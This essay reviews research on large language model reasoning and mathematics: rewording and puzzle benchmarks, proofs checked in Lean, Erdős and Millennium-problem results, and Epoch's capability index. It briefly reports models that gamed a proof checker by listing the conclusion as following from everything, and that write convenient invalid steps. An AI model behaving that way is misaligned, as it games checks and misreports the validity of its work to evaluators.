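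Adding irrelevant details lowered scores far more. In one question, someone picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, yet some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such details lowered the score of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, by 17.5 points and that of Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini by about 65.

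The Apple team concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data. The kiwi result supports this, but it has another possible explanation. School problems almost never include an unnecessary number. A pupil who has noticed this might also subtract the five, misunderstanding the question despite knowing how to add.

### Puzzles that grow

A second Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), made puzzles larger without changing their rules. Its best-known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A third peg can hold disks along the way. To move ten disks, you move the top nine to the third peg, move the largest to its destination, and then move the nine on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the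 number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks need 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Three disks need 7, five need 31 and ten need 1,023.

The team also used a river crossing, a game of jumping checkers and a block-stacking task. They compared reasoning models, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its long chain of thought switched on, with similar models that answered more directly. The direct models did about as well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored zero. Close to that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had not reached their output limit. Even when the prompt included the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi, the models failed at about the same size.

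Deveci and Ataman cite both Apple papers as evidence that models generalize poorly. Critics objected to the puzzle paper within days. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short reply by Alex Lawsen that listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author, collected many of their objections. Lawsen later described the reply as a joke that went viral, but its main points deserve an answer.

One was that the models ran out of space. Apple allowed them 64,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model writes one at a time. If a move takes about ten tokens, fifteen disks need over 300,000, so no model could have listed the solution. Ten disks need only about 10,000, however, and the models were already failing there. (Some of them announced that they would stop because the list was getting long, which Apple's scoring counted as failure.)

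Another criticism was that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. With six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, nobody can get everyone across under the rules, so the models scored zero on puzzles they couldn't have solved. This was a real mistake, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 crossings.

Lawsen also reported that models did well with fifteen disks if they could write a program that printed the moves. The models could therefore state the rule in a usable form, but they may not have worked it out themselves, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses.

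### One mistake in a thousand moves

Suppose a model gets each move right with the same probability *p*, regardless of earlier moves, and never corrects itself. Its chance of completing *m* moves without an error is *pᵐ*. The ten-disk Tower of Hanoi takes at least 1,023 moves, so a model with 99.9% accuracy per move has a 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%, chance of completing them all without an error.

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
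|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 0 | about 0 | 4% |

The same model in the 99.9% column appears to have mastered the puzzle at five disks and not to understand it at all at fifteen. Failure on a long puzzle therefore can't show by itself whether a model lacks the rule or has it and occasionally slips. The location of the errors would help tell these apart. Occasional slips should occur in different places on repeated attempts, while a model that lacks part of the rule should keep failing at the same kind of move.

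Apple also found that giving models the procedure didn't help, so the difficulty was probably in carrying it out. But accumulated errors can't explain the failure on the small river-crossing puzzle, because a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete all 11 crossings about 99% of the time. Apple suggested that this puzzle was rare in the models' training data.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) rejects the Tower of Hanoi as a test of reasoning because its solution repeats one fixed pattern, so long versions mostly test bookkeeping. That seems right, although most long arguments also involve bookkeeping.

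### The same queue described twice

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, October 2026) combined Apple's two methods by varying both the size of a problem and its wording. It scored the two wordings as a pair.

Their program puts *n* people in a queue and describes the queue in shuffled sentences that each compare two neighbours. For four people it might produce "Mona is in front of Tess. Ravi is in front of Mona. Tess is in front of Joel. Is Ravi in front of Joel?" The program then turns some of the sentences around and shuffles them again, which gives "Joel is behind Tess. Ravi is in front of Mona. Tess is behind Mona" with the same question. The answer is yes both times. The queues had from 4 to 1,024 people, doubling at each step, with 200 pairs of questions for each size. Half of the correct answers were yes.

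To pass, a model must answer every version of every question correctly, at every size. A test can show that a model fails this condition but can't prove that the model meets it, because nobody can ask all the questions. Jiang and Zhai therefore also report how often a model gets both versions right, both wrong, or only one right. The table averages over all sizes. Tossing a coin for each question would give 50% in every column except "both right", where it would give 25%.

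| Model | Original wording | Reworded | Both right | Original, with left/right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1% | 89.8% | 85.4% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5 | 94.1% | 87.1% | 83.6% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.4% | 72.9% | 63.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75.9% | 71.4% | 59.9% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.0% | 72.0% | 54.6% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.6% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 64.2% |

Pairing the problems is useful because it shows effects of wording that overall accuracy can hide. GPT-5-mini was almost equally accurate on the two versions, but in about a third of the pairs it got exactly one version right. These errors went in both directions, so they cancelled out when the two accuracies were compared.

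Some of this inconsistency arises because the models choose their words partly at random. To measure this, Jiang and Zhai also sent the original questions a second time, unchanged. GPT-5-mini gave the same answer 75.1% of the time on identical questions and 67.1% on reworded ones, so most of its inconsistency was present without any rewording. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer 96.4% of the time on identical questions and 87.9% on reworded ones. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, nearly all of the harm came from turning the sentences around, and shuffling them made little difference.

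The results in the last column of the table are harder to excuse. These questions use the same queues, with "to the left of" in place of "in front of". GPT-4.1 lost 22 points on them, and it answered yes to 78% although yes was right for only half. Invented words had mixed effects. Qwen3.5-27B handled "more zorbic than", but every model tested on the made-up directions "vorpward" and "morpward" did little better than chance on reworded questions, even though the prompt defined the two words as opposites.

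### What the queues can and can't show

A queue of 1,024 people has 1,023 links, which happens to be the number of moves needed for ten disks. A model that followed each link with 99.9% accuracy, and guessed whenever it lost track, would be right about 68% of the time (36% plus half of the other 64%). GPT-4.1 scored 68.5% on the reworded questions of this size and GPT-5 scored 68.0%. These models wrote out no steps, so the match isn't evidence that they worked this way, but it shows how little we can learn from such a score about what caused the errors.

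Jiang and Zhai point out that the task also has a shortcut. The question always concerns the two ends of the queue. Ravi appears in only one sentence, in front of someone, so he must be first. A model that uses this shortcut doesn't have to build a chain, so success on a long queue doesn't prove that it can. Failure is also ambiguous, since the model may have failed to find the one sentence it needed among a thousand others.

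More seriously, all six models answered with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum, and not writing anything down may limit what a model can compute. Jiang and Zhai tested GPT-5.4 separately at several reasoning settings. Across queues of up to 1,024 people, its score on the original wording rose from 77.1% without reasoning to 99.9% at high effort, and it scored 99.4% on the reworded questions at high effort.

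At 2,048 people, GPT-5.4 at high effort still scored 94.0% on the original wording but only 65.0% on the reworded questions. Length may explain less of this drop than it seems to, because the rewording also changed. In GPT-5.4's shorter queues, the program made its changes in one unbroken stretch at the end, whereas at 2,048 it scattered them at random, which other models had generally found harder. Nobody seems to have tested GPT-5.4 at high effort on shorter queues with scattered changes, so its near-perfect scores on shorter queues may slightly overstate its ability.

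With reasoning on and a limit of 24,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B often ran out of tokens before finishing, which is the problem Lawsen had raised. When it finished, it was right at least 99.6% of the time on both wordings, but the unfinished answers lowered its overall scores to 87.0% and 79.1%.

Jiang and Zhai also trained the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, on queues that used other words. When it learned by copying correct answers, it reached 100% on the wordings it had practised and stayed at about 56% on "in front of". Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards raised that to 81.2%, although the model had never practised with those words either. This is more than the shallow generalization that Spiesberger and colleagues found, but very long queues still defeated it. (The training data and methods differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't establish that reinforcement learning is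 better in general.)

An accident during the project may be its best argument for testing in pairs. An early version of the program listed everyone's names in queue order at the top of the question. A model trained on those questions learned to read the list, and it scored at least 99% at every size, up to 2,048 people. Once the names were in random order, it scored 62.3% on the original wording.

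### Proofs that a program can check

The queue problems need only a yes or no answer, which a model can get right for a bad reason. In May, Arkoudas and Batzoglou instead asked 24 models to write proofs in a small logical language that the prompt explains in full. The problems use letters in place of facts, so knowledge of the world doesn't help, and they fit on a few pages, so the models don't run out of space.

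The best models now score 99% on Arkoudas and Batzoglou's simple problems, such as deriving a conclusion from a few statements joined by "and", "or" and "if". That score depended on a checker that repairs small errors. Arkoudas and Batzoglou noticed that models often had the right plan but left out a bracket or named the left half of "A and B" instead of the right. Their program fixes such errors and stops at the first serious one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60% under strict checking and 94% with repairs, so an ordinary checker would have greatly underrated it.

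In a harder set of 300 problems, each line of a proof gives a statement and cites up to five earlier lines that it follows from. A program checks whether it does. Before the limit of five, OpenAI's models had tried one-step proofs that listed the conclusion as following from everything. A third set uses shorter problems, mostly from the same source as the simple ones, but allows only three patterns of axiom and one rule of inference. The scores below include the repairs.

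| Model | Simple problems | Harder problems | Three axioms, one rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 72% | 71% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 53% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 85% | 48% | 16% |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 57% | 6% | 7% |

The last column shows how much the permitted steps matter. Claude Opus 4.5 proved nearly every problem in one system but only about a seventh in the bare system, where the problems were somewhat easier. Logicians also find the bare system laborious, so switching systems changes more than the surface of the problems.

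The harder set is more useful for telling slips from missing ideas, because its most difficult problems aren't its longest. Every model solved less than 40% of one family of problems, in which the contradiction depends on counting. For example, some of the statements might together force at least five of a set of letters to be true, while others together allow at most four. No statement mentions a number, and no small group of statements conflicts, so the solver has to discover that there is something to count. The leading models did very well on long chains of simple implications, so they seem to have failed the counting problems because they missed this idea, not because the reasoning was long. Models do sometimes find the key idea, though. In over a dozen problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked out that the letters encoded the colouring of a network with three colours, and it then reasoned about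 the network directly.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found surprisingly elementary errors. For example, GPT-5.2 once concluded A15 from "A16 or A15". They collected 928 faulty steps, one from each proof in which any of nine leading models had made such an error, and asked each model whether its own steps were valid. The models rejected every step and rated most of them trivial to judge. A model that always said no would have done equally well, since all the steps were wrong, but these models also supplied counterexamples.

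So the models had the rule but failed to apply it, which no Tower of Hanoi score could have shown. This doesn't explain why they slipped. Arkoudas and Batzoglou attribute the slips to the load of writing a long proof. The slips could also come from a missing idea, if a model that can't find a way to the conclusion writes down a convenient step and carries on, as students do in exams.

They also appear to overstate how common the problem is. From an index of 0.62 for GPT-5.2, they infer a nearly 40% chance that one of its proofs contradicts its own judgment. But their formula deliberately magnifies small error rates. GPT-5.2 contradicted itself in 58 of 300 proofs, or 19%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 161 of 300, more than half.

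### Which models still fail

Among the more recent models tested, GPT-5.4 still fails on the reworded queues of 2,048 people, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fail on most of the counting proofs. Neither paper covers GPT-6 Astra, which nearly completed ARC-AGI-3. Apparently no one has published a rerun of *GSM-Symbolic* or Apple's puzzles on the leading models of 2026, so the well-known results come from models that are one or two years old. Given how much reasoning improved GPT-5.4's results on the queues, those older results are a poor guide to what a rerun would find.

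### Would people pass?

Jiang and Zhai take the word "competence" from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who in 1965 distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of it. For example, most readers get confused by "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped", although each part of it follows ordinary grammar. Linguists attribute the confusion to limits on memory rather than to ignorance of English.

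By the same reasoning, a model that fails on a problem with 1,024 names may still have learned what "in front of" means. Jiang and Zhai accept that a failure doesn't reveal its internal cause, but their pass condition counts every failure as evidence against competence, including those that Chomsky would have attributed to performance. Their test would be better described as a measure of reliability. The check on faulty proof steps comes closer to Chomsky's distinction, because it separately tests whether the model has learned the rule it has just broken.

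Neither paper tested people. Arkoudas and Batzoglou say that a competent person writing proofs would not make such elementary blunders, which is plausible for a mathematician who rereads the proof but less so for one writing a first draft quickly. Nobody could read 1,023 shuffled sentences about a queue once and say who was in front. Most people could work it out with a pencil and an afternoon, but over 200 such queues they would surely make some mistakes and so fail the pass condition too. The fair comparison is between a person with a pencil and a model with its chain of thought, and probably few people could match GPT-5.4's 99.4% on queues of up to 1,024 people.

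## Mathematics: from benchmark problems to open problems

Rewording a problem can reveal that a model relied on a memorized copy. An open problem is a stricter test because it has no known solution to memorize. Between mid-2025 and late 2026, AI systems went from failing nearly all of the hardest benchmark problems in mathematics to solving problems that had been open for decades. Mathematics is probably the clearest case of benchmark gains followed by new results.

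In 2024 the leading systems were built specifically for mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Both combined a language model with older search algorithms, and AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that allows proofs to be checked by computer. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports that an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems the following year, in ordinary language and without tools. OpenAI said the model had received very little training aimed at the olympiad.

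### FrontierMath's known answers

Olympiad problems and their solutions soon appear online, so Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, asked mathematicians to write new problems. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a benchmark of hundreds of these problems, most of which Epoch keeps private. Nearly all have a definite answer that a program can check. A far easier problem of the same form is to count the ways to colour the faces of a cube with up to three colours, counting rotated copies as one. The answer, 57, is hard to guess and easy to check, but a model gets full credit for it whether or not its argument is sound.

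Tier 4, the hardest part, had 50 problems when Epoch launched it in July 2025, and the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last remaining problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated.

The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, with 43 problems. The update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A wrong answer key marks correct answers as wrong, so the 5% may have been too low. But the correction can't account for most of the rise. Even if Tier 4 was as flawed as the rest and the early model had been right on every flawed problem, its score would still have been under 50%.

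In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports a similar rise in FrontierMath scores, from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September, well ahead of most forecasts. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

A project called First Proof tested AI systems on problems that fall between benchmark problems and open ones. Mathematicians had solved these problems in their own research but had not yet published the solutions. In the second round, at least one of four AI systems earned a passing grade on 7 of the 10 problems. Marking a proof is much harder than checking a numerical answer. Judging the 39 submissions took thirty expert referees, and the organisers would have to repeat that work for every new system.

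### Lean, and what a check guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so precisely that a program can check every inference. Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem pencils (a b : Nat) : a * b = b * a :=
  Nat.mul_comm a b
```

The first line states that *a* × *b* equals *b* × *a* for any natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). The second line proves it by citing a theorem from Lean's library. If it cited the matching theorem about addition instead, Lean would reject the proof, because that theorem has a different conclusion. A long proof has many such steps, and a small program at Lean's core, the kernel, checks them all.

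Once the kernel accepts a proof, we know that the conclusion follows from Lean's axioms, unless the kernel has a bug. We don't know that the formal statement means what its author had in mind. Lean also accepts this:

```
theorem oddity : 3 - 5 = 0 :=
  rfl
```

The word `rfl` tells Lean to compute both sides and check that they match. They do, because Lean treats these as natural numbers, which can't be negative, so its subtraction stops at 0. The proof is valid, but anyone who reads the first line as ordinary arithmetic will misunderstand what it proves. In the formal statement of a famous conjecture, the mismatch could be in a definition many layers down, and someone who knows the mathematics has to look for it.

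Formal proofs are also long. The de Bruijn factor is the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human version, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) explains. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, in 18 pages. The Lean version takes 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), mostly because the proof relies on a deep result that Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, didn't yet contain.

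### Sixty-eight problems from Erdős

The unit distance conjecture came from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed more than a thousand problems. AI companies often announce solutions to these problems, sometimes carelessly. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive said that GPT-5 had solved ten of them, but the model had only found already published solutions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

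Even genuine solutions are hard to interpret. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out in a 2026 lecture that companies announce successes and not failures, so nobody knows the success rate. They also often don't disclose the cost or how much people helped, and it can be unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tried to fix this with a controlled test. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026, looking for ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computation and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean without human help or internet access. A checker called Comparator confirmed that the submission proved exactly the given statement, without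 redefining its terms or adding axioms.

Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 solved none.

Epoch then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets. These don't count towards its score, but they brought its total to five.

| Problem | Subject | Result | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
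| 74 | Colouring infinite networks | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside dense networks | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How dense a network can be while avoiding a pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 is the easiest to explain. In the set {1, 2, 4, 8}, every subset has a different sum. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also has this property, and its largest number is smaller. How small can the largest number be? Doubling each time gives a largest number of half of 2ⁿ for a set of *n* numbers, and mathematicians had found sets that reduced this to about 22% of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured in 1931, when he was 18, that the percentage could not get arbitrarily close to zero. Astra proved that it can. (The cheaper of its two solutions came from the benchmark run itself, but at $405 it was over budget, so Epoch didn't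 count it.)

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time it tried, so its score of two wasn't luck. Most of the failures don't look like bad luck either, since Epoch made 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures and solved none of them. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

In the same month, one model scored 97.6% on very hard problems with known answers and 3% on open ones. Todd expected such a gap, but part of it comes from the rules. A model that finds a correct argument still has to formalize it within the budget, and may first have to rebuild standard results that Mathlib lacks.

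The gap also began to close quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, and many of these solutions came from a single release by OpenAI. FrontierMath could not have measured the progress from Astra to the model behind that release, because Astra had already reached the top of its scale.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

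OpenAI first described the newer model, which it has not named, on 8 September. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to solve one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The problem is whether a smooth flow always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's proof describes a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up until the equations break down. A smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which one version of the official problem allows.

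About 10,000 copies of the model worked on the proof at once, passing messages to each other. They finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

People still made some important choices. OpenAI's staff started the project after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems. The rumour alone was valuable because it suggested that such problems could now be solved. The staff also moved agents to Navier–Stokes when a related problem was solved, and they used another AI tool to pass useful ideas between groups.

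The rumour turned out to be about Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a different problem about fluids. Scientific American reported that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning of their method. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release. It thinks it unlikely that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but says it can't rule this out.

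OpenAI published both the written proof and the Lean code, so others can check them. Two days after the announcement, International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Institute had not accepted it. Todd said in late October that the proof still lacked formal validation, by which he probably meant acceptance by mathematicians. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result on the same equations, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

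### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the unnamed model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The manuscripts include claimed solutions to famous problems in computer science and algebra. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and an average result took roughly as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

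The rough total we now have partly answers Tao's complaint about missing failures. It doesn't give us a success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, and one family may contain several proofs of the same thing.

The evidence is stronger for some manuscripts than for others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts the day after the release, after a sign error came to light, which left the 719 in the title. It also revised fourteen others, and it acknowledges that more of the unformalized proofs may contain errors.

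News reports disagree about whether OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that it had, while International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the group had not endorsed them. The second account seems more likely, since nobody could have refereed hundreds of research papers so quickly.

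OpenAI also told reporters that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, but it did not publish the prompts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. Checking the proofs in Lean can't verify OpenAI's claim, because a valid proof contains no record of how much help its author had.

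### The Riemann hypothesis

One of the October results concerned the Riemann zeta function, which takes complex numbers as input. The function is zero at the negative even numbers and at infinitely many other points. The positions of those other points determine how far the count of prime numbers strays from its average trend. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that those points all have a real part of 1/2. OpenAI claimed a proof that none has a real part above 7/8, which would already have been a major advance.

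On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and an internal version of Claude had proved the full hypothesis. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. In the note, which thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes at length, Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting, and that he led Claude to the right version of the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

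The checking was much more thorough than for OpenAI's results. A day later, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the statement and the proof in a declaration quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They ran several independent checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, so a bug in one program is very unlikely to have let an error through.

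They also addressed the risk that the formal theorem might state something other than the hypothesis. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the year before. Specialists had written that statement before any proof existed, so they could not have tailored it to fit one. Two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

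Sutherland rebuilt all 175,187 files of the proof and found that its main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). He also checked the generalized hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions, whereas the joint certificate covers only the original. Inc. Russia reported that he had finished by 27 November and that all the main tests succeeded. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

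The Clay Institute has not recognised the solution. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In early December its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided whether to award the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

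No one fully understands the proof yet, including Alpöge. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that the mathematician Brian Conrad criticised him for releasing it in that state. Conrad's former student Alessandro Masullo had released his own unfinished proof the same day, after nearly twelve years of work without AI. Conrad's criticism is fair as a view of what mathematics is for, but it is no reason to doubt that the theorem is true.

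How Alpöge and Claude divided the work is much less certain than the theorem. The only account comes from an Anthropic employee, who gave it in the week the company went public. He describes a collaboration in which an expert chose the direction, so the proof is weaker evidence of Claude's unaided ability than Epoch's test is of Astra's.

### Is mathematics a special case?

A sceptic can accept these results and still doubt that they are good evidence of general reasoning. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards unusually well, because programs such as Lean can now check whole proofs as well as final answers. Developers can also produce unlimited practice problems by varying existing ones, for example by replacing a cube with another solid or three colours with four. Tasks such as planning a wedding or negotiating a treaty have no comparable automatic check and can't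 be attempted a million times.

Testing models on open problems mostly removes the worry about contamination. No solution to any of the 68 Erdős conjectures was known in August 2026, and the models in Epoch's test had finished training on new material before then. But this does not answer the sceptic's point about practice. A developer can train a model intensively on mathematics without showing it the solution to an open problem, and the skill it gains may not carry over to other subjects.

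The pieces of a solution may also have been in the training data. One of Astra's results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, according to Scientific American, which considered it less novel than it had first seemed. One of the later paper's authors still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". People solve open problems this way too, as Adamczewski and Bloom point out, and experts can take a long time to tell a new idea from a clever arrangement of old ones. Tao had said in March that the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Alpöge's account fits the second possibility, but other mathematicians can't judge whether the account is right until they understand the proof.

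The results show far broader generalization than Spiesberger and colleagues found, where practice on one benchmark failed to help with a closely related one. OpenAI says it used one procedure for most of its October results, which range from number theory to statistical physics. This is good evidence of general reasoning within mathematics.

How far the skill extends beyond mathematics probably depends on how much other work can be checked. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about dangerous AI, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI systems. *Understanding AI* says the skill may hardly extend past mathematics and programming. Deciding between these views would take evidence beyond the proofs themselves, on whether models that improve at mathematics also improve at other things.

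In all of these cases, people had also chosen the problem. Adamczewski and Bloom note that Erdős was as celebrated for his questions as for his theorems. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right lemmas, the smaller results that make up a proof, is often much harder than proving them. A proof of 17 million lines must contain thousands of lemmas. If Claude thought of most of them, it can already do part of what Litt describes, but we cannot check this because Alpöge has not published the conversations.

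## The Epoch Capabilities Index: one factor behind many benchmarks

Models that do well on mathematics tests usually also do well on tests of programming, science and common sense, as we would expect if skill in mathematics carries over to other work. These results correlate closely enough that Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). People disagree about why one number works so well, and about whether the distance between two ECI scores means anything.

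### How Epoch fits the index

Averaging each model's scores would not work, because few models have taken the same tests, and a 60% on a hard test may be more impressive than a 90% on an easy one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses a method similar to item response theory, which statisticians developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. In the current version, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

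expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

This is an S-shaped logistic curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. One far below should score close to 0%, and one far above close to 100%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises in between. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| Expected score | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
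|---|---|---|
| Model with an ECI of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Model with an ECI of 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Model with an ECI of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Epoch doesn't know any of the capabilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so it estimates them all together by looking for values that would produce the models' actual scores. This works because some models have scores on more than one test. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 0.1, and an old model scores 50% on the easier one, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. A newer model scores 88% on the easy test, which puts it about 20 points above that test's difficulty, and 27% on the hard test, which puts it about 10 points below that one's. The hard test must therefore be about 30 points harder. If a third model scores 50% on the hard test, it is about 30 points more capable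 than the old model, even though those two models have no test in common.

Real scores never fit this neatly, so Epoch calculates a range of plausible values for each model and publishes the average along with the range. The calculation uses only benchmark scores, not release dates or computing power. It also allows for less random variation near the ends of the curve. If scores on a benchmark typically stray by 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50%, they should stray by only 6 when it is 90%. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores outside that range give little information about how capable the model is.

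Epoch fixes the index's arbitrary scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 159 and Claude Fable 5 had scored 161, with GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of both, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. The best score had risen by more than a point a month since GPT-5.

### What a gain in score is worth

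The formula can be rearranged to show how much capability a gain in score represents. If a model's score is *p*, then *α*(*C* − *D*) equals ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), the log-odds of success. Going from 2% to 4% raises the log-odds by 0.71, and going from 10% to 20% raises them by 0.81. These steps are nearly equal, although the first adds 2 percentage points and the second adds 10. Going from 10% to 12% also adds 2 percentage points but raises the log-odds by only 0.20. Dividing a step in log-odds by the slope, *α*, converts it into ECI points. The improvement from 10% to 20% would take about 10 ECI points on WeirdML and 4 on ARC-AGI.

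Small gains on a very hard test can therefore indicate large improvements. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra 62.7% in the Standard harness. In log-odds, the two improvements are both about 3.0, though the first received far less attention. But such comparisons are unreliable when scores are this close to zero. If GPT-5.5 had scored 0.8%, the first improvement would have been about 2.4.

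### How far benchmarks agree

Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks in pairs to see whether they ranked models in the same order. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks from the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two from different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

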